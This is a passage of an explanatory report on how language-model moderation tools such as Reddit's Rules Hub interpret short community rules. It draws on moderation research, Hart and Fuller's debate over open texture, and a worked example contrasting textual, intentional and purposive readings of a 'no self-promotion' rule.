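# How AI enforcers should interpret the rules that online communities write for themselves

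## Community rules and the AI systems that enforce them

Large online platforms host many smaller communities that users set up and run, such as topic-based subreddits on the discussion site Reddit, servers on the chat service Discord, and guilds, or lasting groups of players, in online games. The people who run a community usually write a short list of rules. For most of these platforms' history, the same people, nearly all unpaid, also read members' posts and removed whatever broke the rules, with some help from software that searched for forbidden words.

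Language models have begun to judge whether a post breaks a community's rule, given the text of both. In August 2026 Reddit opened a tool of this kind, Rules Hub, to every newly created subreddit. The model has to interpret a rule before applying it, since a rule such as "no low-effort posts" can be read in several ways, and its interpretation may differ from what the community meant.

In this report, a community rule is a rule that the people running a single subreddit, server or guild have written, and it applies only there. Platform policy is the set of rules that the company running the platform writes for every community it hosts. A moderator is a person, usually a volunteer, who writes and enforces a community's rules. An AI enforcer is a language model that reads a rule and a post and decides whether the post breaks the rule, or recommends a decision.

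### Two layers of rules

Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, trace Reddit's system of governance to 2008, when users gained the power to create and control subreddits. They identify three written sources of authority over anyone who posts there: the company's user agreement and content policy; "reddiquette", a site-wide code of manners that users wrote; and the rules that each subreddit's moderators set, typically in a sidebar. Reddiquette is mostly advice, but people regularly lose posts for breaking the company's policy or a subreddit's rules.

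Different people enforce each layer. An older version of Reddit's policy leaves community rules to moderators and platform-wide rules to the company's own staff, whom it calls admins. That version requires users in every subreddit to "respect the privacy and safety of others". Reddit can also act against a whole community, as it did in June 2015 when it closed five subreddits for harassing individuals. The Verge's *Reddit owes its moderators more than an updated hate speech policy* describes the company as setting a "floor" that no one may go below, while each subreddit may raise the "ceiling" by adding stricter rules, as many do.

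In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a subreddit about software whose source code anyone may read and reuse, barred AI projects. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, reports that they also added rules that shut out people who maintain a project alone and people who do not speak English. Reddit as a whole allows solo programmers and posts in Portuguese, so these are community rules, binding only in that subreddit. Velasco (2026), in *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English*, describes the same ban as aimed at AI-coded projects. Zorz's description covers a speech recogniser that someone coded by hand but not a calculator that a chatbot wrote, while Velasco's covers the calculator but not the speech recogniser. An enforcer has to choose between these readings each time somebody posts a speech recogniser.

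Discord servers and guilds have the same two layers of rules under other names. Discord's Community Guidelines forbid harassment on every server, and a server for fans of a television series might add that spoilers belong in one channel only. Blizzard, the publisher of *World of Warcraft*, forbids all players to use cheating software, and a guild might add that anyone who signs up for Thursday's raid (a battle that needs a large group) must turn up or send word. Both community rules are hypothetical but typical. A language model can apply a rule only to conduct that reaches it as text or as some other input it can process. It can read guild chat, but whether a player turned up on Thursday has to be checked against the attendance list, and much of what guilds make rules about is also outside the model's reach.

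### What the rules look like

Community rules are short, and each community has few of them. Fiesler and colleagues drew 1,000 English-language subreddits at random from a set of 10,000 in November 2016 and had researchers copy out their rules by hand. They found 3,789 rules in 523 of the subreddits, or about seven per subreddit that had any. The number varied widely, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the average.

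The other 477 subreddits had no rules, which Reddit allows. When the same team ran a classifier over the descriptions of 100,000 subreddits the following spring, it found rules in only about a quarter, because the larger set included many quiet or abandoned communities. Activity was a better predictor of whether a subreddit had rules than age or number of subscribers. Topic also mattered. Nearly four in five of the subreddits for writing and for art had rules, compared with 6% of the personal ones, where a few friends talk to each other. So a community tends to write rules once strangers arrive, because they can't be expected to know what the regulars take for granted.

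Fiesler and colleagues sorted the rules into 24 categories, and a single rule could fall under several. Some categories cover conduct that any platform would forbid, such as harassment, hate speech, and publishing someone's personal information. Others make sense only in particular communities, including rules on spoilers, reposts, title formats, links to outside sites, and off-topic posts. A few do not concern the content of posts, such as rules about how members should vote or notices of how moderators will punish offenders.

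In 2025, researchers conducted a much larger census, collecting 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 subreddits and classifying them by 17 attributes. Rules about the content of posts were by far the most common kind, and 89.74% of the communities had at least one. This helps automated enforcement, since a post's content is the only information an AI enforcer is sure to have. But most of the rules in a given subreddit may still be about other things.

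Both studies also cover how rules are phrased. A restrictive rule forbids something ("no memes"), while a prescriptive rule tells members to do something ("put your city in the title"). An enforcer applies a restrictive rule by looking for something that should not be in the post, and a prescriptive rule by checking whether something is missing. Even the simplest software can do this check if the required item has a fixed form, such as a tag in square brackets. But if the rule is "explain what you have already tried", a person or an AI system has to judge whether two vague sentences amount to an explanation.

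Communities presumably write many of their rules in response to incidents. In *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue that operational accounts, in which a rule exists to solve a problem of running the community, are incomplete because rules also come from a community's relations with others. They draw on institutionalist theory, which explains much of what organisations do by the example and expectations of their peers, and on ecological theory, which looks at how neighbouring groups share or compete for members. If they are right, subreddits have some rules because similar subreddits have them, and an AI enforcer looking for the purpose of such a rule may find that the community borrowed it.

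In an interview reported by 9to5Mac, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, called community rules "sometimes strict and sometimes esoteric". He was concerned that newcomers break these rules by accident and have their first post removed. An AI enforcer also starts out as a newcomer, with broad general knowledge but no knowledge of the particular community.

### From matching patterns to reading the rule

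AutoModerator, Reddit's older tool, checks new posts against conditions that moderators write into a configuration page. A condition may concern a word or pattern in the post, the site a link leads to, or a fact about the author's account, such as its age or karma (the running score an account earns from other users' votes). When a post meets the conditions, AutoModerator takes the action the moderators specified, such as removing the post or holding it for a moderator.

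A hypothetical houseplant subreddit has the rule "No selling". To have AutoModerator enforce it, a moderator lists phrases that sellers use, such as "for sale" and "price includes shipping", and adds the addresses of a few shops. The tool will catch most of the obvious sales posts. It will also remove a post that warns members about a fraudulent "for sale" listing, and it will let through "my cuttings need a new home, message me with what you'd offer". The moderator can keep adding phrases and exceptions for as long as they are willing to.

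The moderator who picks the phrases does all the interpreting beforehand. AutoModerator never processes the rule itself. If somebody changed the sidebar to "Selling welcome" but forgot to update the configuration page, the tool would keep removing the same posts.

Moderators nevertheless depend heavily on AutoModerator. Shagun Jhaver, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech and a moderator of several subreddits, studied the tool with three colleagues. They moderated subreddits themselves and interviewed 16 other moderators of some of the site's most popular ones. MIT Technology Review (2019) summarised their finding that the tool saved labour but humans still had to correct its mistakes, including by reversing some of its removals. Moderators accept this because of the scale of the work. Reddit's transparency figures show that moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in the second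 half of 2025, and that automated systems, including AutoModerator, handled 68.6% of those removals, or about 55 million. If only one in a hundred of these were a mistake, there would be more than half a million mistakes.

A language model changes the order of events. After a member submits a post, software assembles a prompt, the text given to the model. It contains the rule with any explanation the moderators have added, a description of the community, the post, and an instruction to decide whether the post breaks the rule. The model returns a verdict in a fixed form, perhaps with a reason or a degree of confidence. If the verdict is that the post breaks the rule, ordinary software carries out the action the moderators have chosen and records it in a log. For a subreddit with eight rules, the software can ask about each rule separately or include all eight in one prompt.

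The model now interprets the rules afresh for each post. The houseplant seller who asks for offers no longer slips through for lack of a keyword, and the member who warns of a fraud has a fair chance of being left alone. In principle, editing a rule changes what the enforcer does from the next post on. But nobody has decided in advance whether giving cuttings away in return for postage counts as selling. The model will decide that when the case comes up, and the moderators may learn of the decision only if they look.

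The prompt should include a description of the community along with the rule, because "no politics" means something different in a subreddit about gardening than in one about the history of Brazil. A long-serving moderator would also know about earlier decisions on similar posts, a running joke, or the fact that the author has posted the same link four times since Monday. This information is usually missing from the prompt unless somebody adds it.

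Any capable general-purpose model can fill this role, and some companies have built models specially for it. Older moderation classifiers learn a fixed set of categories, such as hate speech or sexual content, from large numbers of labelled examples, and adding a category requires new labels and new training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 with weights that anyone can download, instead takes a developer's written policy and a piece of content at run time and returns a classification with its reasoning. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning over every post takes time and computing power. A company enforcing a platform-wide ban on fraud might well prefer to collect the examples, but a subreddit whose moderators thought of a rule last week has only the written rule to work from.

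Discord has moved in the same direction, more tentatively. Its built-in AutoMod lets server administrators block messages with ready-made filters for spam and slurs or with their own lists of keywords and patterns. In 2023 Discord also began testing a version built on OpenAI's models that would alert moderators when a message seemed to break the server's own rules. Chat is harder to moderate than a forum in at least one respect, because a short message often makes no sense without the messages before it, so the software has to select how much of the conversation to give the model.

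### Rules Hub

Reddit's tool is the largest attempt so far to give volunteer moderators this design. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, says it uses language models to judge whether a post or comment matches the "intent" of a subreddit rule. Moderators still write the rules and choose which ones the system enforces automatically, so a subreddit can have it enforce "no selling" and leave "be kind" to its human moderators.

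For each of those rules, moderators then choose what happens when the model finds a violation. The system can send the post to the moderation queue, where items wait for a moderator's review. It can filter the post, which on Reddit means hiding it until a moderator approves it, or it can remove the post. This choice determines who is affected by a mistake. If the system wrongly sends a post to the queue, a moderator loses a few seconds. If it wrongly filters a post, the author has to wait, perhaps through the hours when anyone would have read it. If it wrongly removes a post, the post stays down unless the author complains or a moderator happens to go through the log.

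Two other features help moderators see how the model interprets their rule. They can preview a rule by running it on older posts before they switch it on, and they can read logs that record why the system acted. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's promise of "logs and insights to understand how community rules are performing". The preview is more valuable because it lets moderators compare the model's decisions with cases they remember before the rule can do any harm. The logs cover only posts on which the system acted, so they omit violations it missed, and moderators still need to check the reasons it gives for removals.

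Reddit tested Rules Hub over several months with moderators from more than 700 communities, including members of its Mod Council Network, which the company consults. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that the site has over 100,000 communities, so the test reached less than 1% of them, and moderators who join a company's council are probably not typical. The tool has been available to all newly created subreddits since August, and a wider release is due later in 2026. The company told moderators that the tool is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

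Starting with new subreddits is cautious in that they have few members to affect and no elaborate AutoModerator configuration to lose. But they also have hardly any old posts on which to preview a rule, and no past decisions to show what their moderators mean by it. Older, more complicated communities are best placed to notice a misreading, but they will keep their existing setups for now.

According to The Next Web, Rules Hub and two other tools, Safety Filters and Post & Comment Guidance, will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, while AutoModerator will keep its other functions. Reddit has promised not to change any community's existing enforcement until tests with moderators show that the replacements work.

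Post Guidance acts earlier than the rest, while the author is still writing. PiunikaWeb reported that by March 2026 it could detect a link in a draft, check it against the community's rules and warn the author before the post went up. 9to5Mac's *Your Reddit posts will now be less likely to break the rules* describes an AI check, also tested by Reddit, that users can run on a post before they submit it. A warning is gentler than a removal and saves moderators work, but it is harder to supervise. If the model misreads a rule and the author gives up on the post, there is no removal for the author to contest or for a moderator to find in the queue and overturn.

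### What moderators object to

In the best-known complaint about Rules Hub, a moderator told Reddit that the tool could enforce only 2 of their subreddit's 8 rules, and added that "Automod is load bearing". The remark reached the wider public through a weak source, Scott's newsletter item *Reddit mods*, whose byline suggests that an AI system wrote much of it. Scott attributes the remark to a discussion on r/modnews, the subreddit where Reddit announces changes to moderators. It is one person's report on one subreddit, and Scott does not list the eight rules or explain why the tool could not enforce six of them.

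The complaint is believable, though. Eight rules is close to the average that Fiesler and colleagues found, and a good share of the rules in their 24 categories can't be enforced by a system that looks at one post at a time. A limit of one promotional post a week depends on what else the author has posted that week. A ban on reposts depends on everything anyone has posted before. A minimum account age depends on the account's data, which AutoModerator can easily check. A language model without the necessary data cannot make up for it by understanding the rule better. The count of 2 in 8 may therefore reflect what Reddit had connected to the model by August more than how well the model reads. Scott also reports that Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that the tool is "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but maintained that migration is the goal. That agrees with the company's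 more guarded statement about large communities.

Many subreddits use AutoModerator to turn away accounts that are too new or have too little karma. Reddit calls these thresholds "invisible barriers" for genuine newcomers and wants communities to rely on them less as its own detection improves. Moderators set them because they also stop spammers and people who open new accounts to evade bans, and a moderator can't lower a threshold for newcomers without lowering it for those accounts too. Reddit's approach depends on its systems telling honest newcomers from returning troublemakers, and moderators will have to clean up if those systems get it wrong.

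Others fear wrongful removals. Hutchinson expects that false positives (removals of posts that broke no rule) may increase as moderators step back from assessing posts directly, though he notes that Reddit has promised to keep a high level of human oversight. The value of that oversight depends on how people review the items that reach them. The Next Web cites research from the Wharton business school in which people accepted an AI's output 80% of the time. The research did not study moderation, so the 80% rate should not be applied to it, but a volunteer with two hundred items in the queue has a strong incentive to accept the AI's decisions without checking them.

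Some of the resistance is practical. When Reddit began to show moderators AI-suggested reasons for a removal, PiunikaWeb reported that one of the top comments on the announcement called the feature "AI crap I have to scroll past", and moderators who work from their phones disliked the clutter most. The same update gave moderation teams a training queue, which PiunikaWeb judged more favourably. New moderators use it to practise on real examples from their own subreddit, and experienced ones attach explanations of the difficult calls, which supply local knowledge that a five-word rule leaves out.

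A lack of trust underlies these complaints. It dates from 2023, when Reddit changed the price of its API, the interface through which outside programs read and act on the site. The change forced several popular apps to close and set off a protest across the site. The August 2026 announcement tightened access again: Reddit will gradually restrict new requests to use the public API, and third-party apps and moderators' own bots must move to its Developer Platform. A $1 million programme will help app makers with the move. A community that dislikes how Rules Hub interprets its rules can still choose not to turn it on, but any other enforcer it builds will have to run inside Reddit's system.

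## Why a short rule does not settle every case

An AI enforcer has to decide whether a particular post breaks a rule that may be only a few words in a sidebar. Most posts are easy to judge. An advert for discount sunglasses breaks "no selling" on any reading, and a photo of a fern doesn't. But there are at least four ways a rule's wording can leave it unclear whether a post is allowed. The differences between them matter because moderators can fix some by adding a sentence but can't fully fix others.

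### Four kinds of doubt

A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rule from r/fantasyfootball, where people manage imaginary teams of real American football players: "No individual threads of any kind specific to your team or league." "Your team" could mean the imaginary team a member manages or the professional club the member cheers for. Regulars presumably assume the first meaning and have never noticed the second.

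The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a word as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. Under the rule "no excessive posting", one post a week is fine and forty a day is excessive, but no particular number in between marks the change. Human readers also have trouble with vague words. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people disagree about whether a lift is a vehicle, and they don't always agree with their own earlier answers.

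A gap is a case that nobody foresaw. Suppose a photography subreddit has had the rule "credit the photographer" since 2015, and someone posts a picture that an image generator made from a typed description. The rule might require crediting the person who typed the description, crediting the software, or no credit at all, and the moderators in 2015 had no view on which.

A rule can have an unwritten exception, where its words cover a post but the moderators would leave it up anyway. For example, a subreddit for runners might have the rule "no medical advice". A member mentions that one side of her face has been numb since breakfast, and somebody tells her to call an ambulance immediately. That reply is clearly medical advice, but moderators would be very unlikely to remove it.

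It helps to imagine asking the people who wrote the rule about each case. They can say at once what "your team" means, because they had one meaning in mind. They can answer just as fast about the ambulance, although it never occurred to them to write the exception down. They may have an answer on whether five posts in a day is excessive, but it won't settle what to do about four. The photography moderators will have to discuss the generated picture before they can answer, because they have not yet formed an opinion. An enforcer's guess about what "your team" means can be right or wrong, but if it rules on the generated picture before the moderators have discussed it, it is making the community's rule for them.

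### No vehicles in the park

The standard example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) imagines a law against taking a vehicle into a public park. The law plainly bans cars, but it may or may not ban bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argues that a general word needs a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with it, but that there will always be "a penumbra of debatable cases" around that core. Deduction can't settle these cases. If roller skates are vehicles, it follows that they are banned, but somebody has to take responsibility for deciding whether they are vehicles.

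Hart returned to the park example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he used the term "open texture". He meant that however smoothly a general rule works in ordinary cases, its application will be indeterminate at some point. He took the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, and Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, asks whether law has an open texture beyond that of the language its rules use. The language alone is enough to make a five-word sidebar rule indeterminate in some cases. Guidelines for interpretation, and any explanations a moderator adds to an AI enforcer's prompt, can reduce the number of doubtful cases but can't eliminate them, because they are also written in general words.

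Hart traces open texture to two handicaps of rule-makers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and so their own aim is partly unsettled. The people who banned vehicles had decided that peace and quiet mattered more than letting cars in, but they hadn't weighed it against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car because they hadn't thought of that case. They had no intention about it to discover, so someone has to choose now, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite. In a gap like this, Rules Hub may have no "intent" to match.

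The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought Hart had conceded too little. His counterexample was a working military truck that people wanted to set up in the park as a memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains, the truck would plainly count as a vehicle in ordinary talk, yet Fuller denied that anyone could know whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, even the core meaning of a word is open to doubt, as well as its edges. Whether the words or the purpose should win, the truck shows that a post can fit a rule's wording and still be one that the community wants to keep. Hart did not think such exceptions stop a rule from being a rule. "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," he wrote. Someone who breaks a promise to visit a friend because another person is dangerously ill hasn't shown that promises don't bind.

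David Turner turned the "no vehicles in the park" rule into an online game to make a point about content moderation. Players read the rule and some instructions, then say whether each of a series of examples breaks it. In *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, Luu analysed the answers of 36,902 people and found 9,432 different sets of them. The most common set, which one commenter had called "crystal-clear", was given by 11.7% of players. The second and third most common sets differed only on a broken wartime tank in a memorial, a case much like Fuller's memorial truck.

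The figures make disagreement look greater than it is, because two players count as disagreeing if they differ on a single question. If nine in ten people gave the majority answer to each of twenty questions, independently, only about 12% would give it on all twenty. So the result is compatible with broad agreement on most questions. But a moderation team also has to judge a long series of posts, and a member who agrees with nine decisions in ten will still regularly see ones they think are wrong.

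### Why a community might want a vague rule

Moderators, like lawmakers, sometimes choose a vague word on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* contrasts a speed limit, which is fairly precise, with a law against careless driving. Traffic law needs both because no measurable limit could cover all the ways people drive badly.

Hart describes how lawmakers who insist on precision pick out a few features of the plain case and treat them as decisive, whatever else may be true of the case at hand. This makes the rule predictable, but it settles future questions "in the dark", before anyone knows what will be at stake. A moderator does the same by having AutoModerator enforce "no selling" through a list of phrases.

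Small communities have further reasons to prefer a general rule to a precise one. Suppose a subreddit has 800 birdwatchers and two volunteer moderators. If the rule is "at most three posts a day", one member can make three dull posts every day, and the moderators have to remove another member's fourth post even if it shows a bird that nobody has seen in the county for decades. "No excessive posting" lets them limit the dull posts and keep the photo of the rare bird. It is also short enough that newcomers may read it, and the moderators don't have to draft clauses for situations that may never arise in a group that size.

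Under a short rule, members don't know beforehand what is allowed, and moderators have less to point to when they act. PC Gamer reported on a forum for the game *Kingdom Come: Deliverance 2* whose publisher had dropped explicit bans on racism, homophobia and neo-Nazism and now just asked people to be nice. The writer objected that the old rules had given clear and specific grounds for action. A publisher runs that forum, so it isn't a self-governing community, but a volunteer who has to explain a ban to an angry member would need those grounds just as much.

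A vague rule also leaves a decision to whoever applies it. When the two birdwatchers wrote "excessive", they knew every regular's habits and expected to judge for themselves what counted. If they switch on an AI enforcer, a model will make that judgment instead, even though the wording of the rule hasn't changed.

### How thirteen communities bend their rules

Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, found unwritten exceptions in all 13 communities they studied. Their ethnography was a joint project of the consultancy ReD Associates and Jigsaw, a Google unit that was developing a tool for scoring comments against community rules. The communities were on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky, and ranged from about 1,000 to 20 million members. The researchers spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 ordinary members. They read along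 in moderators' private channels, had moderators talk through particular decisions step by step, and compared the official rules with what people were doing.

Moderators told the researchers that a healthy community shows unwavering respect for its rules, but the researchers then watched them relax those rules. All 13 communities had "release valves", the study's term for times or places where the written rules apply less strictly. The sample was small, and the team chose it for variety, not at random. Still, if only four in five communities had release valves, a random draw of 13 would all have them about one time in eighteen. An enforcer that applies every written rule everywhere and at all times will probably make some mistakes in most communities.

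The simplest case is a subreddit that bans self-promotion but lets members present their own projects on "Promo Friday". An enforcer given only the post and the rule "no self-promotion" lacks both the exception and the day of posting, so it would remove promotional posts on Fridays too. Moderators can easily fix this by adding the exception to the prompt and having the software supply the time of posting. Someone also has to choose which time zone applies, since Friday morning in Auckland is still Thursday in New York.

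A Discord server about UFOs had rules against personal attacks, spamming, religion and politics. But in its "conflict-resolution" channel, the moderators let members call each other names and flood each other with messages, often for hours. They did still remove bullying and racist slurs and stereotypes. An AI enforcer would need to be given the channel's name, which isn't in the post but is easy to supply. It would also have to distinguish permitted name-calling from forbidden bullying, but the exception is unwritten and its limits are vague. The only way a model might learn those limits is from examples of what the moderators had removed and what they had left alone.

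In a popular subreddit, a long-time user wrote "snitches get stitches" in a heated thread. A senior moderator had the comment removed quietly, without a warning to the user. The moderators didn't think the user meant to start violence, but the senior moderator remembered that the phrase had set off fights there before and expected it to do so again. An AI enforcer could detect that the thread was heated if the software included the surrounding comments, but the phrase's history was in a moderator's memory. Abonizio and colleagues name no written rule that the comment broke, and say it didn't clearly violate platform policy. A model might also have been right to remove the comment, but for the wrong reason, because it looks like a threat. The same model would presumably also remove the phrase in a subreddit about gangster films.

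The hardest case comes from a subreddit about gender and identity. Someone answered a post about queer experiences with a long personal story that included the words "I'm a real woman". This could be a trans woman affirming who she is, or someone else implying that trans women aren't women. The moderators looked at the author's profile, past posts and other communities, and found activity in anti-trans spaces. They concluded that the comment was probably meant to provoke, and removed the comment and its author under the rule "no discrimination".

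The rule in this case was clear enough, and the doubt was about the comment. Redrafting "no discrimination" would not have helped an enforcer work out who was speaking. The moderators relied on the author's history, which an enforcer with only the rule and the post could not have seen. Software could fetch that history, though moderators might hesitate to let a model ban people based on whom they associate with elsewhere. The moderators' conclusion was also an inference, and the study does not include the author's side.

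Abonizio and colleagues list five layers of context that moderators consult: the content itself, the thread around it, the user, the community's norms and sensitivities, and current events across the platform. An enforcer given only the rule and the post has the first layer and whatever the rule reveals about the community. The researchers call their cases typical but give no count, and people explaining their decisions to a researcher may tend to choose memorable ones. The cases show that a post's text can be insufficient for a decision, but measuring how often this happens would require more data.

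### Reading the norms off the removals

The enacted norm is the standard that moderators actually apply, whether or not anyone has written it down. Ethnographers can study it in 13 communities but hardly in thousands. At that scale, researchers can infer it from records of what moderators removed.

For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues saved Reddit comments as people posted them between May 2016 and March 2017, and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. After cleaning, they had 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits. They trained a classifier on each subreddit's decisions and used all 100 to predict whether each subreddit would have removed each comment. To find "macro norms", which hold across most of Reddit, they looked at the comments that at least 96 classifiers predicted their subreddits would remove. They identified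 8 macro norms, 21 "meso norms", which hold in a group of subreddits, and 15 "micro norms", which hold in just one.

The macro norms include the expected bans on racist slurs and personal attacks, but the local norms are more unusual. Moderators in some subreddits removed comments that only said thanks, possibly because such comments add nothing for other readers. On r/askscience they removed theories that people remembered from high school. On r/AskReddit they removed comments that cited Wikipedia to support an argument, although no written rule forbade it. A model that applied only general norms of politeness and the rules in the sidebar would have left many of these comments up.

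Three of the researchers tried to name the norm behind each of 100 topics by reading ten sample comments per topic. For 32 topics, they could not tell which norm the comments had broken. Noise from the classifiers may explain part of that, but the researchers were also outsiders reading comments without the conversations around them, which is roughly an AI enforcer's position.

Removals also can't reveal what the study calls "passive norms", which moderators have never had to enforce because nobody has broken them. A subreddit may strongly oppose spoilers, but its removal record won't show this until someone posts one. Nearly every norm in a new subreddit is passive.

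Kim and colleagues took the same data, leaving out three subreddits that no longer exist, and asked which words and phrases go with removal in each of the other 97. They added comments that had stayed up, so that half of each training set consisted of removals, and trained a separate model for each subreddit. An ordinary classifier gives a verdict on a whole comment without showing what drove it. Theirs has to score a comment in two pieces. The software cuts a random stretch $t_1$ out of the comment and keeps the remainder as $t_2$. The model $f$ scores each piece without access to the other, giving one number for "removed" and one for "kept", and the prediction depends only on the sum:

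$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(t_1) + f(t_2)\big)$$

The softmax function turns the two totals into probabilities. Because the cut point is unpredictable, the model has to learn sensible scores for fragments. After training, the researchers could give it a phrase alone and take $\mathrm{softmax}(f(t))$ as that phrase's probability of removal. They did this for a shared list of phrases, each one to nine words or word-pieces long, and the resulting table let them compare subreddits phrase by phrase.

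"Russian", for example, scored 0.96 in r/politics against an average of 0.56, because users there were accusing each other of being Russian spies. A score of 0.96 corresponds to 24 removals for every comment kept in the balanced data, where half of all comments were removed. On the live site, moderators remove only about 5% of comments, or one for every 19 they keep, so the same score corresponds to 24 removals for every 19 comments kept, or about 56% removed. The word is still a strong signal of removal, but that rate is far lower than a ban on the word would produce.

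The researchers looked most closely at r/fantasyfootball and r/Games, where models trained on past removals had the largest lead over ChatGPT. In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "thinking about starting" and "should I use" predicted removal. Members use these phrases to ask for advice on their own line-ups, so they fit the written rule against threads about "your team". But the rule allows such questions in some threads, and the data don't show which thread a phrase appeared in.

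In r/Games, the names of games and game companies scored high. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of the companies. They suspect the moderators thought it added nothing to the discussion. That would be hard to guess from "be civil" or a ban on low-quality comments. Place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" also scored unusually high. The researchers attribute this to stricter enforcement of the rule against off-topic posts, which many subreddits have in almost the same words but enforce more loosely.

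Tolerance of personal attacks also varied between subreddits. Direct insults to someone's intelligence scored high on average, but unsolicited advice, which readers may find intrusive, scored much lower in one subreddit than in others. Kim and colleagues think advice may be welcome there.

A score shows that a phrase is associated with removal, but not why. The original data don't separate removals by people from removals by AutoModerator, so a recovered "criterion" may be just a line in an old configuration file. Kim and colleagues also warn that their models may have learned accidental patterns rather than what moderators meant.

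Their own test with the word "mod" supports this. They had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of 60 subreddit models marked all 50 for removal. Real comments showed a similar pattern. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than nine in ten of the comments in the data that mentioned "mod". If that count comes from the balanced data, the removal rate on the live site would be about one in three, still more than six times the usual rate. Perhaps those moderators dislike any discussion of moderation, or perhaps most people who brought it up were being rude. In either case, an enforcer that learned from the removals alone would treat a civil question to the moderators as an offence.

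## What a faithful reading is faithful to

Imagine a knitting forum with the rule "No self-promotion". A member asks how many stitches to cast on when her yarn is thicker than the pattern's. Dana, who has posted there for three years, replies that she built a free calculator for this problem and links to it. An AI enforcer has to decide whether her reply breaks the rule.

The moderators wrote the rule in 2021, after pattern sellers filled the front page with adverts. Since then they have removed every link to a member's own shop but left up nine replies in which members linked to free tools they had made.

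The enforcer could try to be faithful to the rule's words, to what its writers had in mind, to its purpose, or to the enacted norm. On all four readings, an advert for a pattern shop breaks the rule and a photo of a scarf doesn't, but the readings differ on whether Dana broke it.

### The words

In a textual reading, the interpreter works out what the rule's words would convey to a competent member who read them in context. Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia was the best-known advocate of this method in American law. Scalia and Garner (2022), in *A Dozen Canons of Statutory and Constitutional Text Construction*, tell interpreters to give words their everyday meaning unless the context points to a technical one. On a knitting forum, for example, a rule about "frogging" would be about unravelling knitted work. Interpreters should also give general terms their general meaning and add nothing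 that the text doesn't state or reasonably imply.

Self-promotion ordinarily means publicising yourself or your own work. Dana did that, if modestly, and the rule has no exception for free or helpful tools, so on this reading she broke it. Scalia and Garner allow judges to correct or disregard a provision when following it would produce a result that no reasonable person could approve. That doesn't help Dana, because plenty of reasonable moderators would remove her link.

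She could object that "promotion" implies seeking publicity, and she only answered a question. A dictionary won't settle that. The New Republic quotes Frank Easterbrook, a judge and self-declared textualist, warning that a dictionary is only "a museum of words". The broader sense still seems more natural, and the rest of this example assumes it.

The best argument for following a rule's words is fair notice. Members should lose a post only under a rule they could have known about, and the sidebar text is the one version that everyone, including someone who joined this morning, can look up before posting.

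But members also learn rules by watching what moderators remove and what they leave up. Anyone who had seen the nine free tools stay up would reasonably think such links were allowed. Many people never read the sidebar. A moderator of a subreddit that had grown from 15 million to 20 million members in about a month told Abonizio and colleagues that people were commenting without subscribing or reading the rules.

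A textualist can reply that newcomers can't learn from removals, because they can't see the removed posts. They see only the posts that survived, and can't tell whether the moderators approved of them or missed them. The sidebar is still the best source for a newcomer who wants to check what is allowed.

Even so, the argument from notice gives a strong reason not to remove a post that the rule's words permit, but a much weaker reason to remove everything they cover, since leaving up a helpful link doesn't take anyone unfairly by surprise. The people with a grievance would be members who had built their own tools but didn't mention them because they read the rule literally.

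### What the authors had in mind

An enforcer could instead ask what the moderators meant to prohibit when they adopted the rule in 2021. They were thinking of people who sold patterns. Dana sells nothing, so on this reading her reply is probably fine.

The argument for this reading is that the rule binds members because the people who run the forum decided to forbid something, and the wording is their attempt to fit that decision into a line of a sidebar. If the wording covers more than they decided to forbid, an enforcer that follows it will remove posts that nobody decided to ban.

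Goldsworthy says that Scalia and Garner, as "pure" textualists, condemn any departure from a text's meaning to give effect to intentions found outside it. One practical reason is that a legislature has hundreds of members, who may vote for the same bill with different aims. Legislatures do leave records of their debates, but *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) points out that people still argue about how far interpreters should rely on them. A forum usually has no such record, but its rules may have been written by only two or three people, and somebody can ask them what they meant.

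The knitting moderators may not have an answer. Fuller (1958), who posed the case of the memorial truck, explains part of the reason in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* with an invented law against sleeping in railway stations. Fuller suggests that anyone who reads this law will picture a tramp sprawled on a bench, although that is hardly the standard example of sleep. The moderators pictured a pattern seller, but that doesn't tell us whether they had decided to ban pattern sellers, adverts of any kind, or all links to a member's own work. If they never considered the question, the calculator falls into a gap in their rule.

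A defender of this reading can accept that, still follow what the authors intended in the cases they considered, and leave the rest to the moderators. What the moderators then say about Dana may be a new decision rather than a memory of the old one, and who is entitled to make that decision is a separate question.

### What the rule is for

On a purposive reading, a post breaks a rule if forbidding it would serve the rule's purpose, whether that is to promote some good or to prevent some harm. Members can often work out a rule's purpose after its authors have left, and the purpose may settle cases that the authors never considered. "No self-promotion" plausibly exists to keep threads useful to readers rather than to advertisers. Dana's calculator was useful to the person who asked, so on this reading her reply doesn't break the rule.

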